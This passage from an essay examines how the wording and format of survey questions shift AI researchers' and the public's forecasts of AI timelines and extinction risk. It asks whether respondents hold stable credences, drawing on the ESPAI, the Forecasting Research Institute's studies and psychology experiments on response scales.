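Fitting the curves also introduces errors. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a person's points but usually not all three. One researcher gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. But the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that passed through all three points. Taking the median of everyone's curves instead of the average made more difference.

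The doubling appears in both the raw medians (20 and 40 years) and the processed dates (17 and 34), so the processing did not create it. But the smooth curve in the published charts does not directly represent anyone's beliefs, because respondents gave only three numbers each and never saw the curves that statisticians later fitted to them. Even if Ana's three answers came from a settled credence, her fitted curve would be partly a guess about what she thinks of the years in between. If she made the answers up, the curve would make them look more precise than they were.

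### Other surveys that used both forms

The gap is not peculiar to 2023. Fixed-years questions also led to later dates in the 2016 and 2022 editions of the ESPAI. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found the same pattern in a separate survey, run mostly in late 2019. They wrote to researchers who had published at two major AI conferences and used an easier milestone, the point when machines can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. (They also recontacted all 352 respondents to the 2016 survey, and could compare the old and new answers of 49 of them.)

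People who got the fixed-probabilities form probably gave timelines about 43% shorter than those who got fixed years, not 57% shorter as Zhang and colleagues report. Their statistical model predicts the logarithm of each person's 50% date, and the fixed-probabilities form lowers that logarithm by 0.57. Converting back to years means multiplying by *e*^(−0.57), which is also about 0.57, so the timelines were about 57% *as long*. Zhang and colleagues also warn that none of the model's results would survive a strict correction for the number of factors they tested. That is a good reason to doubt the results for most of those factors, but it matters less for the form of the question, because the 2016 survey had already found an effect in the same direction.

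About 310 people answered the forecasting questions, and the researchers excluded only 12 of them for giving probabilities that did not rise with time. So nearly everyone's three answers were in a sensible order, even though their general level depended on the form. Similarly, in experiments by Ariely and colleagues, an arbitrary number changed what shoppers would pay for a keyboard, but almost all of them still offered more for it than for a trackball. This resemblance is weak evidence that people construct their probabilities, because three answers about the same milestone are easy to put in order, and a person with a stored credence and a biased way of reporting it would do so too.

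In at least one survey the gap mostly disappears. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system would first have experiences of its own, such as seeing or feeling pain. Some people got fixed dates and others fixed probabilities. These were the medians:

| | 2024 | 2030 | 2034 | 2050 | 2075 | 2100 |
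|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, fixed dates | 1% | | 25% | | | 70% |
| Researchers, fixed probabilities | | 10% | | 50% | | 90% |
| Public, fixed dates | 5% | | 30% | | | 60% |
| Public, fixed probabilities | | 10% | | 50% | 90% | |

Up to 2050, the researchers' two rows could fit on a single rising curve, and so could the public's. Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the forms in the dates at which the curves reached 50%. But the answers conflict at later dates. With fixed probabilities, the public's median date for a 90% chance of AI experience was 2075, but with fixed dates, its median probability for 2100 was only 60%.

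A fault in the fixed-probabilities question may explain much of that conflict. People could not answer "never", yet when Dreksler and colleagues asked separately about that possibility, the median member of the public gave it a 25% chance. Someone with that view has no true answer to the question about 90%, because she gives the milestone only a 75% chance of ever happening. If she has to name a year anyway, she must invent one, even if the rest of her opinion is settled. The same problem may affect the ESPAI's 90% answers, but it cannot easily explain the gap at 10%, where the question has a true answer for anyone who gives the milestone at least a 10% chance of ever happening.

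These surveys are a problem for the simplest version of the stored-credence view, on which each question form adds its own constant bias. If that were right, a correction worked out for one milestone should work for others. But for machines that can do every task, the fixed-years group's probabilities took twice as long to reach 10% as the other group's. For machines that can do every occupation, they took only a quarter longer (50 years against 40), and for AI experience there was no detectable gap at 50%. A defender of stored credences can reply that the bias depends on the topic, the dates offered and the people answering. This may be true, but each added factor makes the view harder to test and the underlying credence harder to recover.

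### Tasks and occupations

A change in wording can have an even larger effect than a change from years to probabilities. Some respondents to the ESPAI got the question about machines doing every task, while others got one about the "full automation of labor", meaning the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, with both timing forms combined, the forecast for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Earlier editions had similar gaps:

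| Edition | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The raw answers differ just as much. In the fixed-probabilities group, the median date for a 50% chance was 20 years away for tasks and 70 years away for occupations. In the fixed-years group, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations.

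Grace and colleagues call this surprising, because an occupation seems to be either a complex task or a collection of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines the patient, plans the operation, makes the cut and reassures the family. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than a person, it is hard to see what would be left of the surgeon's job. Automating every occupation should therefore come no later than automating every task. The definitions don't easily explain the discrepancy. Both cover what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. The question about occupations requires only that suitable machines *could be built*, which if anything should make the date earlier.

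Still, the questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation", because only the one about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Someone who expects a war or an economic collapse to halt research could reasonably give a later date for occupations. But this would explain the whole gap only if people thought disruption was extremely likely. Suppose Ana gives machines a 30% chance of doing every task within 20 years if science is not disrupted. To bring her overall probability down to 2%, she would have to think disruption was at least 93% likely, since 30% of the remaining 7% is about 2%.

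The earlier questions seem a more promising explanation. Before people gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it. Someone who has just said that machines won't replace midwives for a century will naturally say that automating every occupation will take at least as long. People who got the question about tasks weren't asked to think of a late example, and may never have thought of midwives.

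That explanation fits more than one view of credence. Perhaps researchers have a settled opinion about full automation and the exercise reminded them of a difficulty they already knew about, in which case the answers about occupations are closer to their actual opinion. Or perhaps neither group had an opinion about the date, and each worked one out from the examples it was given. The survey can't distinguish between these possibilities because the definition, the assumption about science and the earlier questions all changed together. An experiment could vary them one at a time, for example by asking about all tasks after people had named the occupation they expected to be automated last.

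Another set of answers in the survey gives a date much closer to the one for tasks. AI Impacts asked researchers how far their own area of AI had advanced towards human-level performance since they began working in it. Extending that rate of progress gave a median of 19 years until human-level performance, compared with direct forecasts of a 50% chance within 24 years for all tasks and 93 years for all occupations. The same researchers, as a group, can therefore seem to expect human-level AI within their careers or long after their deaths, depending on what they are led to think about. This does not prove that answers to the tasks question are closer to researchers' real opinions, since reaching human level in one area is much easier than reaching it in all of them.

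Adamczewski found that people reporting on the survey cited the forecast for tasks far more often than the one for occupations, and recommends combining the two. Adamczewski's combination gives a 50% chance by 2073. Combining the forecasts is a sensible way to stop people from picking whichever number suits their argument, but it doesn't show that a typical researcher holds that view.

### Three questions about extinction

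The ESPAI also varied the wording of its question about catastrophe. Each participant got one of three versions. All of them asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in what that something was, and in whether there was a time limit. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wordings, medians and averages, and Grace and colleagues give the other figures:

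| Cause named in the question | Time limit | People | Median | Average | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

These questions are not equivalent, because only one has a time limit. A catastrophe from AI within 100 years is also a catastrophe from AI, so a consistent person cannot give the version with the time limit a higher probability than the general one. The results fit this, since the version with the time limit had the same median and a slightly lower average.

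A catastrophe that happens because people can't control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI. Another is a war in which people deliberately use AI weapons that work as intended. The question about control therefore describes a narrower event than the general question and should get a lower or equal probability, but its median was twice as high. The 2022 edition had the same result, with medians of 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about control, though fewer than 170 people answered each.

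The doubling makes the inconsistency look larger than it is, because people prefer round numbers. Suppose that 100 people answer and nobody gives a number between 5% and 10%. If 49 of them say 10% or more, the median is 5%, but if two more do, it doubles to 10%. Similarly, the share of people in the survey giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. The averages don't jump in this way, and the average for the narrower event was about a fifth higher. So there is some evidence that naming a specific danger raised people's probabilities when it should have lowered them or left them unchanged, but the effect was modest.

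Medians can also hide differences. Nearly everyone in the survey also answered a question that required them to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among five possible effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as for the general extinction question. But the average was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the extinction question, and 38% of people gave at least 10%, compared with 47%. The medians were the same despite this nine-point difference, whereas a four-point difference between the two extinction questions had accompanied a doubling of the median.

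Comparing the probabilities people gave for "extremely bad" and for extinction is not a strict test. The first might be expected to be higher, because "extremely bad" seems to include more than extinction and the question assumes that very powerful AI will exist. But a respondent could regard permanent human disempowerment as only "on balance bad", or think that weaker AI might destroy humanity first. Having to make five numbers add up to 100% may also have changed how people thought about the problem.

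### What the agreement at 5% shows

In its FAQ, AI Impacts argues that the survey's main finding about risk is robust, since four differently worded questions all had medians of 5% or 10%. This is convincing as a claim about the group, which stayed mostly worried whether or not a question set a time limit and whether it asked about "extinction" or "extremely bad" outcomes. Some changes of wording had no noticeable effect, such as showing half the respondents an extra example, about biased AI systems, when asking how much society should prioritise AI safety research.

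AI Impacts also checked whether the 5% came from people with a special interest in the subject. Among respondents who had given the social effects of very advanced AI little or very little thought, the median was again 5%. This is good evidence that enthusiasts did not drive the result, but much weaker evidence that individuals have stored credences. Some of these people said they couldn't remember ever thinking about the matter, so their agreement with everyone else must come from something other than a considered opinion about extinction. Perhaps they hold a general attitude to new technology that yields similar numbers whenever someone asks, or perhaps 5% is what many people write when they think something is unlikely but worth taking seriously.

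The FAQ considers a version of that last worry, that people who say 5% might mean something far smaller. The worry comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's study, in which members of the public gave vastly lower probabilities when they saw examples of rare events and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone whose real guess was 0.0001% would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about advanced AI have had more chance to consider such comparisons, yet their probabilities are similar to other researchers' or somewhat higher.

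The point about rounding is a good reply to anyone who thinks respondents have a tiny probability in mind and write it down badly, but not to someone who thinks they have no probability in mind. On that second view there is no "real guess" to round, and a person could sincerely arrive at 5% when thinking in percentages and at one in a million after comparing AI with lightning strikes. The evidence about researchers who have thought a lot about AI risk is more helpful, because it suggests reflection does not usually lead people to tiny numbers. But these researchers chose to think about the subject, and those who found the danger negligible may have stopped early.

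### Questions about different events

Some comparisons between surveys can't test consistency, because the questions concern different events or different people answered them. The survey at the Harvard book event adapted the ESPAI's general question about extinction. Before the talk, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, around ten times the AI researchers' 5%. But *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes several differences that could each have raised the number. The event survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so it concerned a more dangerous future. It also offered seven ranges to choose from, while the ESPAI had an empty box. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the danger, and more than two years of rapid AI progress had passed between the surveys.

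A person who was confident that governments would step in could answer 5% to one of these questions and 50% to the other without any inconsistency. Two answers can contradict each other only if the questions are about the same event, or if one event includes the other. The ESPAI's two timing forms, one with fixed years and the other with fixed probabilities, ask about the same event. They give the survey's cleanest comparison, but each person saw only one of them. The ESPAI also asks about extinction from AI and extinction from uncontrollable AI. The first includes the second, so a person should give it at least as high a probability. The questions about tasks and occupations describe the same event only if people understand an occupation as nothing more than its tasks, so the gap between their answers, the largest in the survey, is one of the hardest to interpret.

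## The same people asked more than once

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) went back to people who had already given a probability of extinction and asked for it again in another form, which the ESPAI did not do in 2023. These people took part in a survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the institute held from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years, made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. In the survey, 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US, answered some of the same questions, according to a summary that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute.

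### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, they saw ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster. These were the medians:

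| Event by 2100 | Percentage, no examples | "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The percentages in the first survey make AI 6,000 times as likely to wipe out humanity by 2100 as lightning is to kill a given person, while the later answers make it a hundred times less likely than the lightning death. Yet the ratio of the median for extinction from any cause to the median for extinction from AI stayed roughly the same, at 2.5 in the first survey and 2 in the second. In the experiments with the unpleasant noise, an irrelevant starting price similarly changed what people charged, but they still charged more for longer sounds. We shouldn't give this resemblance too much weight, though, because extinction from AI is one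 kind of extinction, and anyone paying attention would give it the smaller number.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director confirmed that the institute had gone back to the same people. But the medians don't show how many of them changed their answers. Suppose that 49 people out of 100 gave practically zero both times, and the other 51 began at 2%. If only two of those 51 switched to a tiny number, the median would fall from 2% to practically zero. Far more people than that probably changed their answers, since the median fell sharply for both disasters, but only comparing each person's two answers could show how many.

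The follow-up also changed both the format of the answer and the examples. To separate their effects, researchers would need four groups, with and without examples in each format. Each change could plausibly have a large effect. People mostly see percentages in settings such as elections and weather forecasts, where 5% counts as low, and they hear "one in a million" in talk about lotteries. The examples showed very small numbers to people who might not have thought of using them. One reader, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, suggested keeping the "1 in X" format but using more likely events, such as a die landing on 5 (1 in 6) or a person dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the median X stayed in the millions, the format would be mainly responsible.

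A control group would also have helped. Everyone answered in percentages first, and some people may have inferred from the second survey, with its list of rare events, that their first answers had been too high.

In one variation, FRI gave members of the public a list of examples without the least likely ones. Rodriguez and Harris report Karger's finding that several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. Karger suggested that these people might be badly miscalibrated or might just be trying to say the risk is very low. Either way, their number depended on where the list ended. They may well have had a stable opinion that was not a number, something like "as unlikely as anything you can name".

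A stored credence with a fixed bias can't easily explain this. Dividing by 600,000 turns 2% into 1 in 30 million, but it would also turn a worried person's 60% into one in a million. Someone who thinks people have indeterminate credences can say the graduates' attitudes covered everything from 1 in 30 million to 2%. An attitude that broad would leave open whether AI is a smaller danger than lightning or one of the greatest. For the people who picked the bottom option on the list, the range seems to have had no lower limit.

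The examples may still have improved the answers. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed below one in a million. Karger then told her the figure for lightning, 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that people seldom die from lightning now and that allergies to stings are probably a bit more common, and raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the right figure of about 1 in 50,000. Rodriguez evidently already knew something about how the two risks compare, but she needed the lightning figure to construct a good estimate from it.

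Extinction from AI is harder to judge this way. Rodriguez could compare stings with lightning because she knew roughly how people encounter both. A graduate deciding whether AI is more dangerous to humanity than lightning is to one person has no similar knowledge, so she learns from the example what small numbers look like but very little about AI.

### Whether experts would move as far

By September 2024, FRI had not tried the reference events on experts or superforecasters. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's announcement, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. Another reader pointed out that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the new form divided superforecasters' answers by a thousand and experts' answers by ten thousand, the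 superforecasters' median for extinction from AI would fall from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The experts, who now appear eight times as worried as the superforecasters, would then appear slightly less worried. These factors are invented, but the example shows that even the size of a disagreement can depend on the form of the question.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) set out FRI's plans to study the problem. People usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. FRI therefore wanted to know whether top forecasters, with good incentives, could judge tiny probabilities consistently. One proposed method is to ask people only whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as death by lightning. This would be a good test of an individual's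 consistency. If Ana says that AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and a minute later says this is less likely than her being killed by lightning, she has contradicted herself, and new information can't explain why.

### The same question three years later

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues repeated the ESPAI's question about high-level machine intelligence with 49 researchers who had answered it in 2016, giving each the same form of the question as before. The group's combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2062 the first time and by 2076 the second.

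The change was not statistically significant, but this is poor evidence that the researchers had kept their opinions. Zhang and colleagues warn that having so few people makes changes within individuals difficult to test for. Every individual answer could change without moving the combined date. The correlation between people's first and second answers would be more informative. A high correlation would mean that something in these people lasted for three years, though it might be general optimism about technology rather than a curve of probabilities.

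People gave a number of years from the survey, not a calendar date, which makes a sharper test possible. Suppose a researcher answered "46 years" in 2016, which means 2062. If she has a settled date and has learned nothing new, she should answer "43 years" in 2019. If she remembers her old answer, or constructs it again from the same considerations, she will say "46 years" again, which moves her date to 2065. The same shift can occur in the fixed-years form. A date 20 years away is three years later in the second survey, so a person with a settled curve should give it a higher probability. Repeated answers alone could therefore account for about three of the fourteen years by which the group's forecast moved. Hardly anyone says "43 years", so rounding would blur the test, but a longer gap between surveys would help.

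### Holding a number through months of argument

Participants in the XPT had strong reasons to reconsider their forecasts. They made their first forecasts in private, then joined teams, read each other's reasoning and argued. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute reports that few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. The superforecasters' median forecast for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%.

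The gap between the groups fell by about half in percentage points, but the experts' median was still 8 times the superforecasters' at the end, down from 12 times at the start. Karger doubts that debate caused even this much convergence, because the news at the time could have reassured the experts. Dropout could also have narrowed the gap. A reader of the institute's announcement cites dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the experts' median could fall without anyone revising a forecast.

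FRI then organised a smaller, more intensive debate, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, 11 people worried about AI debated 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Both groups forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why their forecasts moved so little.

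Six of the worried participants lowered their forecasts. Three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Even a person with a perfectly settled credence would respond to news in this way.

Many people at the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also kept to their first answers, though they had only about an hour of talk and questions to react to. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 54 of the 89 people chose the same range of probabilities before and after, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Familiarity with the subject made a large difference:

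| How much the person already knew of the arguments | People | Chose the same range | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 52% | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 75% | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 80% | 0% | 20% |

The question stayed the same and the evidence changed, so the newcomers' changes are not instability of form. Someone who hears an argument for the first time should be more willing to change her answer than someone who has heard it fifty times. Some newcomers may also have felt they ought to agree with the speaker. More surprisingly, people who knew little gave about the same probabilities before the talk as self-described experts, and the groups differed only afterwards. The level of a person's answer therefore doesn't show how firmly she holds it. ESPAI respondents who had given AI's social effects little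 thought produced the same median of 5% as everyone else, but some of them may have been as willing to change their answers as these newcomers.

### Conviction, memory and commitment

A debater who still says 25% after eight weeks may have a settled credence, but she may also remember the number or feel bound by it because her teammates have seen it. The organisers of the 2023 debate chose people for each side because of how much they disagreed about the danger, so anyone who moved far would have left the position they were chosen for. One XPT participant thought that strong team identities encouraged "tribal stubbornness". The two students who refused to change their answers even after hearing about the money pump show that people can stick to a pair of answers that could not both reflect one settled preference.

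Another XPT participant said that feedback on a forecast usually took more than a week to arrive, and that by then they had "basically" forgotten everything and could rely only on written notes. Such a forecast is stored in the notes rather than in the forecaster's memory. A forecaster who rereads her notes and keeps the number may agree with her earlier reasoning, or she may lack the energy to redo it. The same participant had spent about 90 minutes on one early forecast, so lacking the energy to repeat that work would be understandable.

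The constructive view is about what existed before the question, so it can accept that these people have stored credences now. Someone might construct an estimate of 25% on the first day of a project and sincerely hold it for the next ten years. The worried participants probably formed their credences long before the project, since the people who recommended them already knew them as experts on the subject. They are among the people most likely to have had a credence before any researcher asked, so it would be a mistake to generalise from them to the graduates in the public survey.

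Changing the form after the debate would be a better test than continuing the debate. If someone who has settled on 20% also answers "1 in 5" when she sees a list of rare events, and someone who has settled on 0.12% answers about "1 in 830", their credences do not depend on the form as the public's answers did. They might just be converting one number into the other, but a person with a stored credence ought to do that, and the graduates apparently did not.

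Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for forecasts that could reveal whether a number is connected to anything else a person believes. Participants looked for "cruxes", questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their view of the danger. To show how large a change a good crux might produce, the report describes a worried person who starts at 25%. She thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, she will lower her probability of catastrophe to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, she will raise it to 29.7%. These figures fit together:

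0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

This is the averaging rule that made weekly swings between 20% and 30% suspicious. If a person gives all four figures separately and they agree, her 25% is part of a larger set of opinions and not just a number she remembers. But if she can see the other three figures while choosing the fourth, the agreement shows only that she can do the arithmetic.

### Whether one person's answers fit together

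Most participants in the 2023 ESPAI answered two questions about disasters on the scale of extinction, one about extinction itself and one about "extremely bad" effects of high-level machine intelligence. The group medians don't show how each person's two answers relate. The questions differ enough that one person's numbers need not match. But if people have settled views about the danger, those who gave the highest probabilities on one question should usually be near the top on the other. If people's rankings on the two questions turned out to be almost unrelated, it would be hard to argue that the answers came from anything lasting.

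The XPT asked the same people about several risks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants who gave higher probabilities of disaster from AI also tended to give higher ones for biological threats and nuclear weapons. In the interview, Karger suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is. If so, a participant answers each question by adjusting a general attitude to the subject, rather than by reporting a stored credence about AI.

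A more mundane explanation for the correlation is that people may use the scale differently, with some writing 5% where others write 0.05%, whatever the topic. One could check by adding questions with known answers, such as the chance of death by lightning. If the people who give high probabilities for AI also greatly overestimate the risk from lightning, much of the correlation comes from how they use the scale.

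Other evidence suggests that people's probabilities about the distant future have little connection with their beliefs about the near future. FRI found that the third of XPT participants most worried about AI made much the same short-range forecasts as the third least worried. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the dates researchers gave for human-level machine intelligence and those they gave for nearer milestones, such as AI writing a bestselling novel. This second result is weak because each researcher gave dates for only three milestones, but one might still expect someone who thinks AI is advancing quickly to give early dates for everything. Either people's long-range answers depend on matters these questions didn't cover, such as how governments will respond to danger, or many people produce each date separately.

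One set of superforecasts shows why apparent contradictions need careful checking. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into a chain of premises, including that people will be able to build AI systems that can plan and pursue goals, that they will have strong incentives to do so, and that some of these systems will seek power and end up disempowering humanity. Superforecasters who assessed the premises gave the whole chain a 1% probability. They also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would arrive by 2070, and a 6% chance that, if it did, it would cause a catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying 40% by 6% gives 2.4%, more than twice the 1% from the chain.

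A person could consistently give both answers, because the 2.4% covers catastrophes up to 2200 and the 1% only those up to 2070. The other 1.4 percentage points could fall in the 130 years in between. Carlsmith's premises also describe only one route to catastrophe, and the systems involved need not meet the other question's definition of AGI.

The figures are group medians too, and medians do not multiply. Take three invented forecasters:

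| Forecaster | AGI arrives | Catastrophe if it arrives | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Second | 40% | 2% | 0.8% |
| Third | 90% | 6% | 5.4% |
| Median | 40% | 6% | 1% |

Each of them is consistent, yet the product of the first two medians is 2.4%, while the median of their individual products is 1%. The superforecasters could therefore have given exactly these medians without any of them contradicting themselves, even if every question had concerned the same event and period. We would need a person's own three answers to show that they were inconsistent.

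The sceptics in the 2023 debate gave answers that were further apart. They put existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, but gave a 30% chance that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or a collapse in human well-being. If that 30% were spread evenly over the period, about 2.3% would fall before 2100. The sceptics can reconcile this with their 0.12% if most of the additional outcomes fall short of existential catastrophe, or if they think the danger is concentrated in later centuries. They seem to expect a slow transition, since their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 in the worried group. This is an unusual case in which people had a good reason to give such different answers when the question changed.

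### Forecasters on their own numbers

Forecasters sometimes know whether they have changed their minds or merely given a different number. Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on keeping AI systems under human control, published a list of probabilities about AI risk in 2023. They included 22% for AI systems taking over and 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He warned readers that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. He explained that sometimes he has considered new evidence, but normally the numbers are just an imprecise expression of his belief.

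The variation looks more orderly in odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 33% is odds of about 1 to 2, 50% is even, and 66% is about 2 to 1. Christiano's odds double or halve from one day to another, and the highest are four times the lowest. In the public survey, the first median was 600,000 times the second. These seem to be different phenomena, because Christiano clearly thinks the danger is serious whichever number he gives, while the graduates' medians imply quite different conclusions about whether to worry at all.

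Christiano's description fits both a stored credence reported with random error and an attitude that settles only a range. If he has a stored credence of about 50%, averaging his answers over many days would recover it, but if his attitude covers everything from a third to two thirds, the average is the middle of that range and represents what he really thinks no better than 40% or 60% would. He would experience the same drift in both cases, so we can't tell from his testimony which is right. His testimony does count against the idea that he knows an exact credence and reports it. The exact digits in figures like 22% and 46% come from writing a number down, and someone who might have written another number the next day has little reason to defend them.

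A person can also give two different figures because they are answering two different questions. In 2024 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said he personally thought the risk of an existential threat was above 50%, but that he didn't usually say so because other people think it is lower. After allowing for the opinions of everyone he knows, he considered 10% to 20% more plausible. Suppose someone's own reasoning suggests 50%, her colleagues average 5%, and she gives her own reasoning a weight of one quarter. Her overall probability is 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 5%, or about 16%, and she could hold both figures steadily for years. Surveys seldom specify which figure respondents should give. If one version of a survey leads her to think through the arguments and another leads her to think about what experts believe, her answers will differ even though neither opinion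 has changed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has resisted giving numbers for when advanced AI will arrive. In a 2021 essay, he wrote that he avoids translating his intuitions into probabilities because he fears the probabilities would be stupider than the intuitions if he relied on them. He thus claims to have a view before anyone asks, but not a numerical one. Refusing to give a number may also be convenient, since nobody can score an intuition for accuracy. Still, his description of what it is like to have an opinion about AI is quite similar to what the graduates' answers suggest.

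The words people use to describe their probabilities vary as much as the probabilities do. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about human extinction from AI and put the chance at perhaps 15%. One of the sceptics in FRI's debate wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". If Khan and the sceptic had answered only in words, a reader would probably have thought the sceptic was more worried.

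People's testimony about their own probabilities is better evidence of instability than of stability. Someone who has just constructed a probability may feel that she remembered it, so she may say she has always thought it even if she hasn't. But a forecaster can notice that she has said 33% and 66% in the same week, and she gains nothing by admitting it. Christiano has spent years on these questions. If his numbers vary that much, a researcher who can't remember ever thinking about the subject is unlikely to have had a more exact credence before taking a survey.

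## Laboratory experiments on how question form moves probability judgements

Surveys about AI often change several features of a question at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up with the public did this, as did the ESPAI's questions about tasks and occupations. Psychologists have varied such features more carefully, usually on topics unrelated to AI. Their experiments suggest which features could have changed the AI answers, and by how much.

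### Scales with room for small numbers

Most American states allow hospitals to hold people against their will if they are mentally ill and dangerous, so courts need some idea of how likely a patient is to hurt someone. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) gave 191 people, mostly students, short descriptions of 32 invented patients. Each description gave eight facts, such as whether the patient had ever attacked anyone and how often they became angry. Participants circled the probability that the patient would harm someone within three years. They then said whether the patient was dangerous, and whether a patient who refused to go to hospital should be forced to.

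About half the participants used an ordinary scale, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. The others used a scale with extra options at the bottom, including 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2% and 5%, and a single option at the top, "greater than 40%". Slovic and Monahan then repeated the experiment with eight of the patients and 137 mental health professionals who do legal work and had been in practice for an average of 12 years.

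| | Ordinary scale | Scale with small values |
|---|---|---|
| Students' average probability of harm | 44% | 12% |
| Patients the students called dangerous | 37% | 31% |
| Professionals' average probability of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Patients the professionals called dangerous | 33% | 33% |

Almost half of the students' answers on the ordinary scale were 50% or higher, while only about 3% of answers on the other scale were "greater than 40%". So if the two groups were otherwise alike, switching scales would have moved at least four in ten of these judgements across the 40% line.

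Yet the patients stayed in nearly the same order. The correlation between their average probabilities on the two scales was .95 for the students and .99 for the professionals, where 1 would be a perfect match. Participants also seem to have paid more attention to an option's position on the scale than to its number. A typical student began to call patients dangerous at 60% on the ordinary scale, the seventh of eleven options, and at 20% on the other scale, the eighth of thirteen. Slovic and Monahan conclude that participants had no consistent, quantitative idea of the probability of harm, and that courts should trust such numbers only to show which patients are more dangerous than others.

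The participants had never met these patients, so they could not have had stored credences about them. But the experiment shows that people can read all the relevant facts, form a firm enough opinion to recommend detaining someone, and still base their probability largely on the scale. The professionals' probabilities halved when the scale changed, while their decisions hardly changed. A similar process could explain why some members of the public chose the bottom option on FRI's shortened list.

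It is less clear whether a scale could also turn 2% into 1 in 30 million. The students' average fell by a factor of less than four, but their scale ended at "less than 1 chance in 1,000", whereas people answering in the form "1 in X" can make X as large as they like. Slovic and Monahan suggested that it might help to have people place each patient on a scale alongside events with well-known probabilities. FRI later used a similar scale, with lightning and presidential births as reference events, and its respondents gave far smaller numbers. Such a scale may be easier to understand, but it isn't neutral, because someone has to choose the events.

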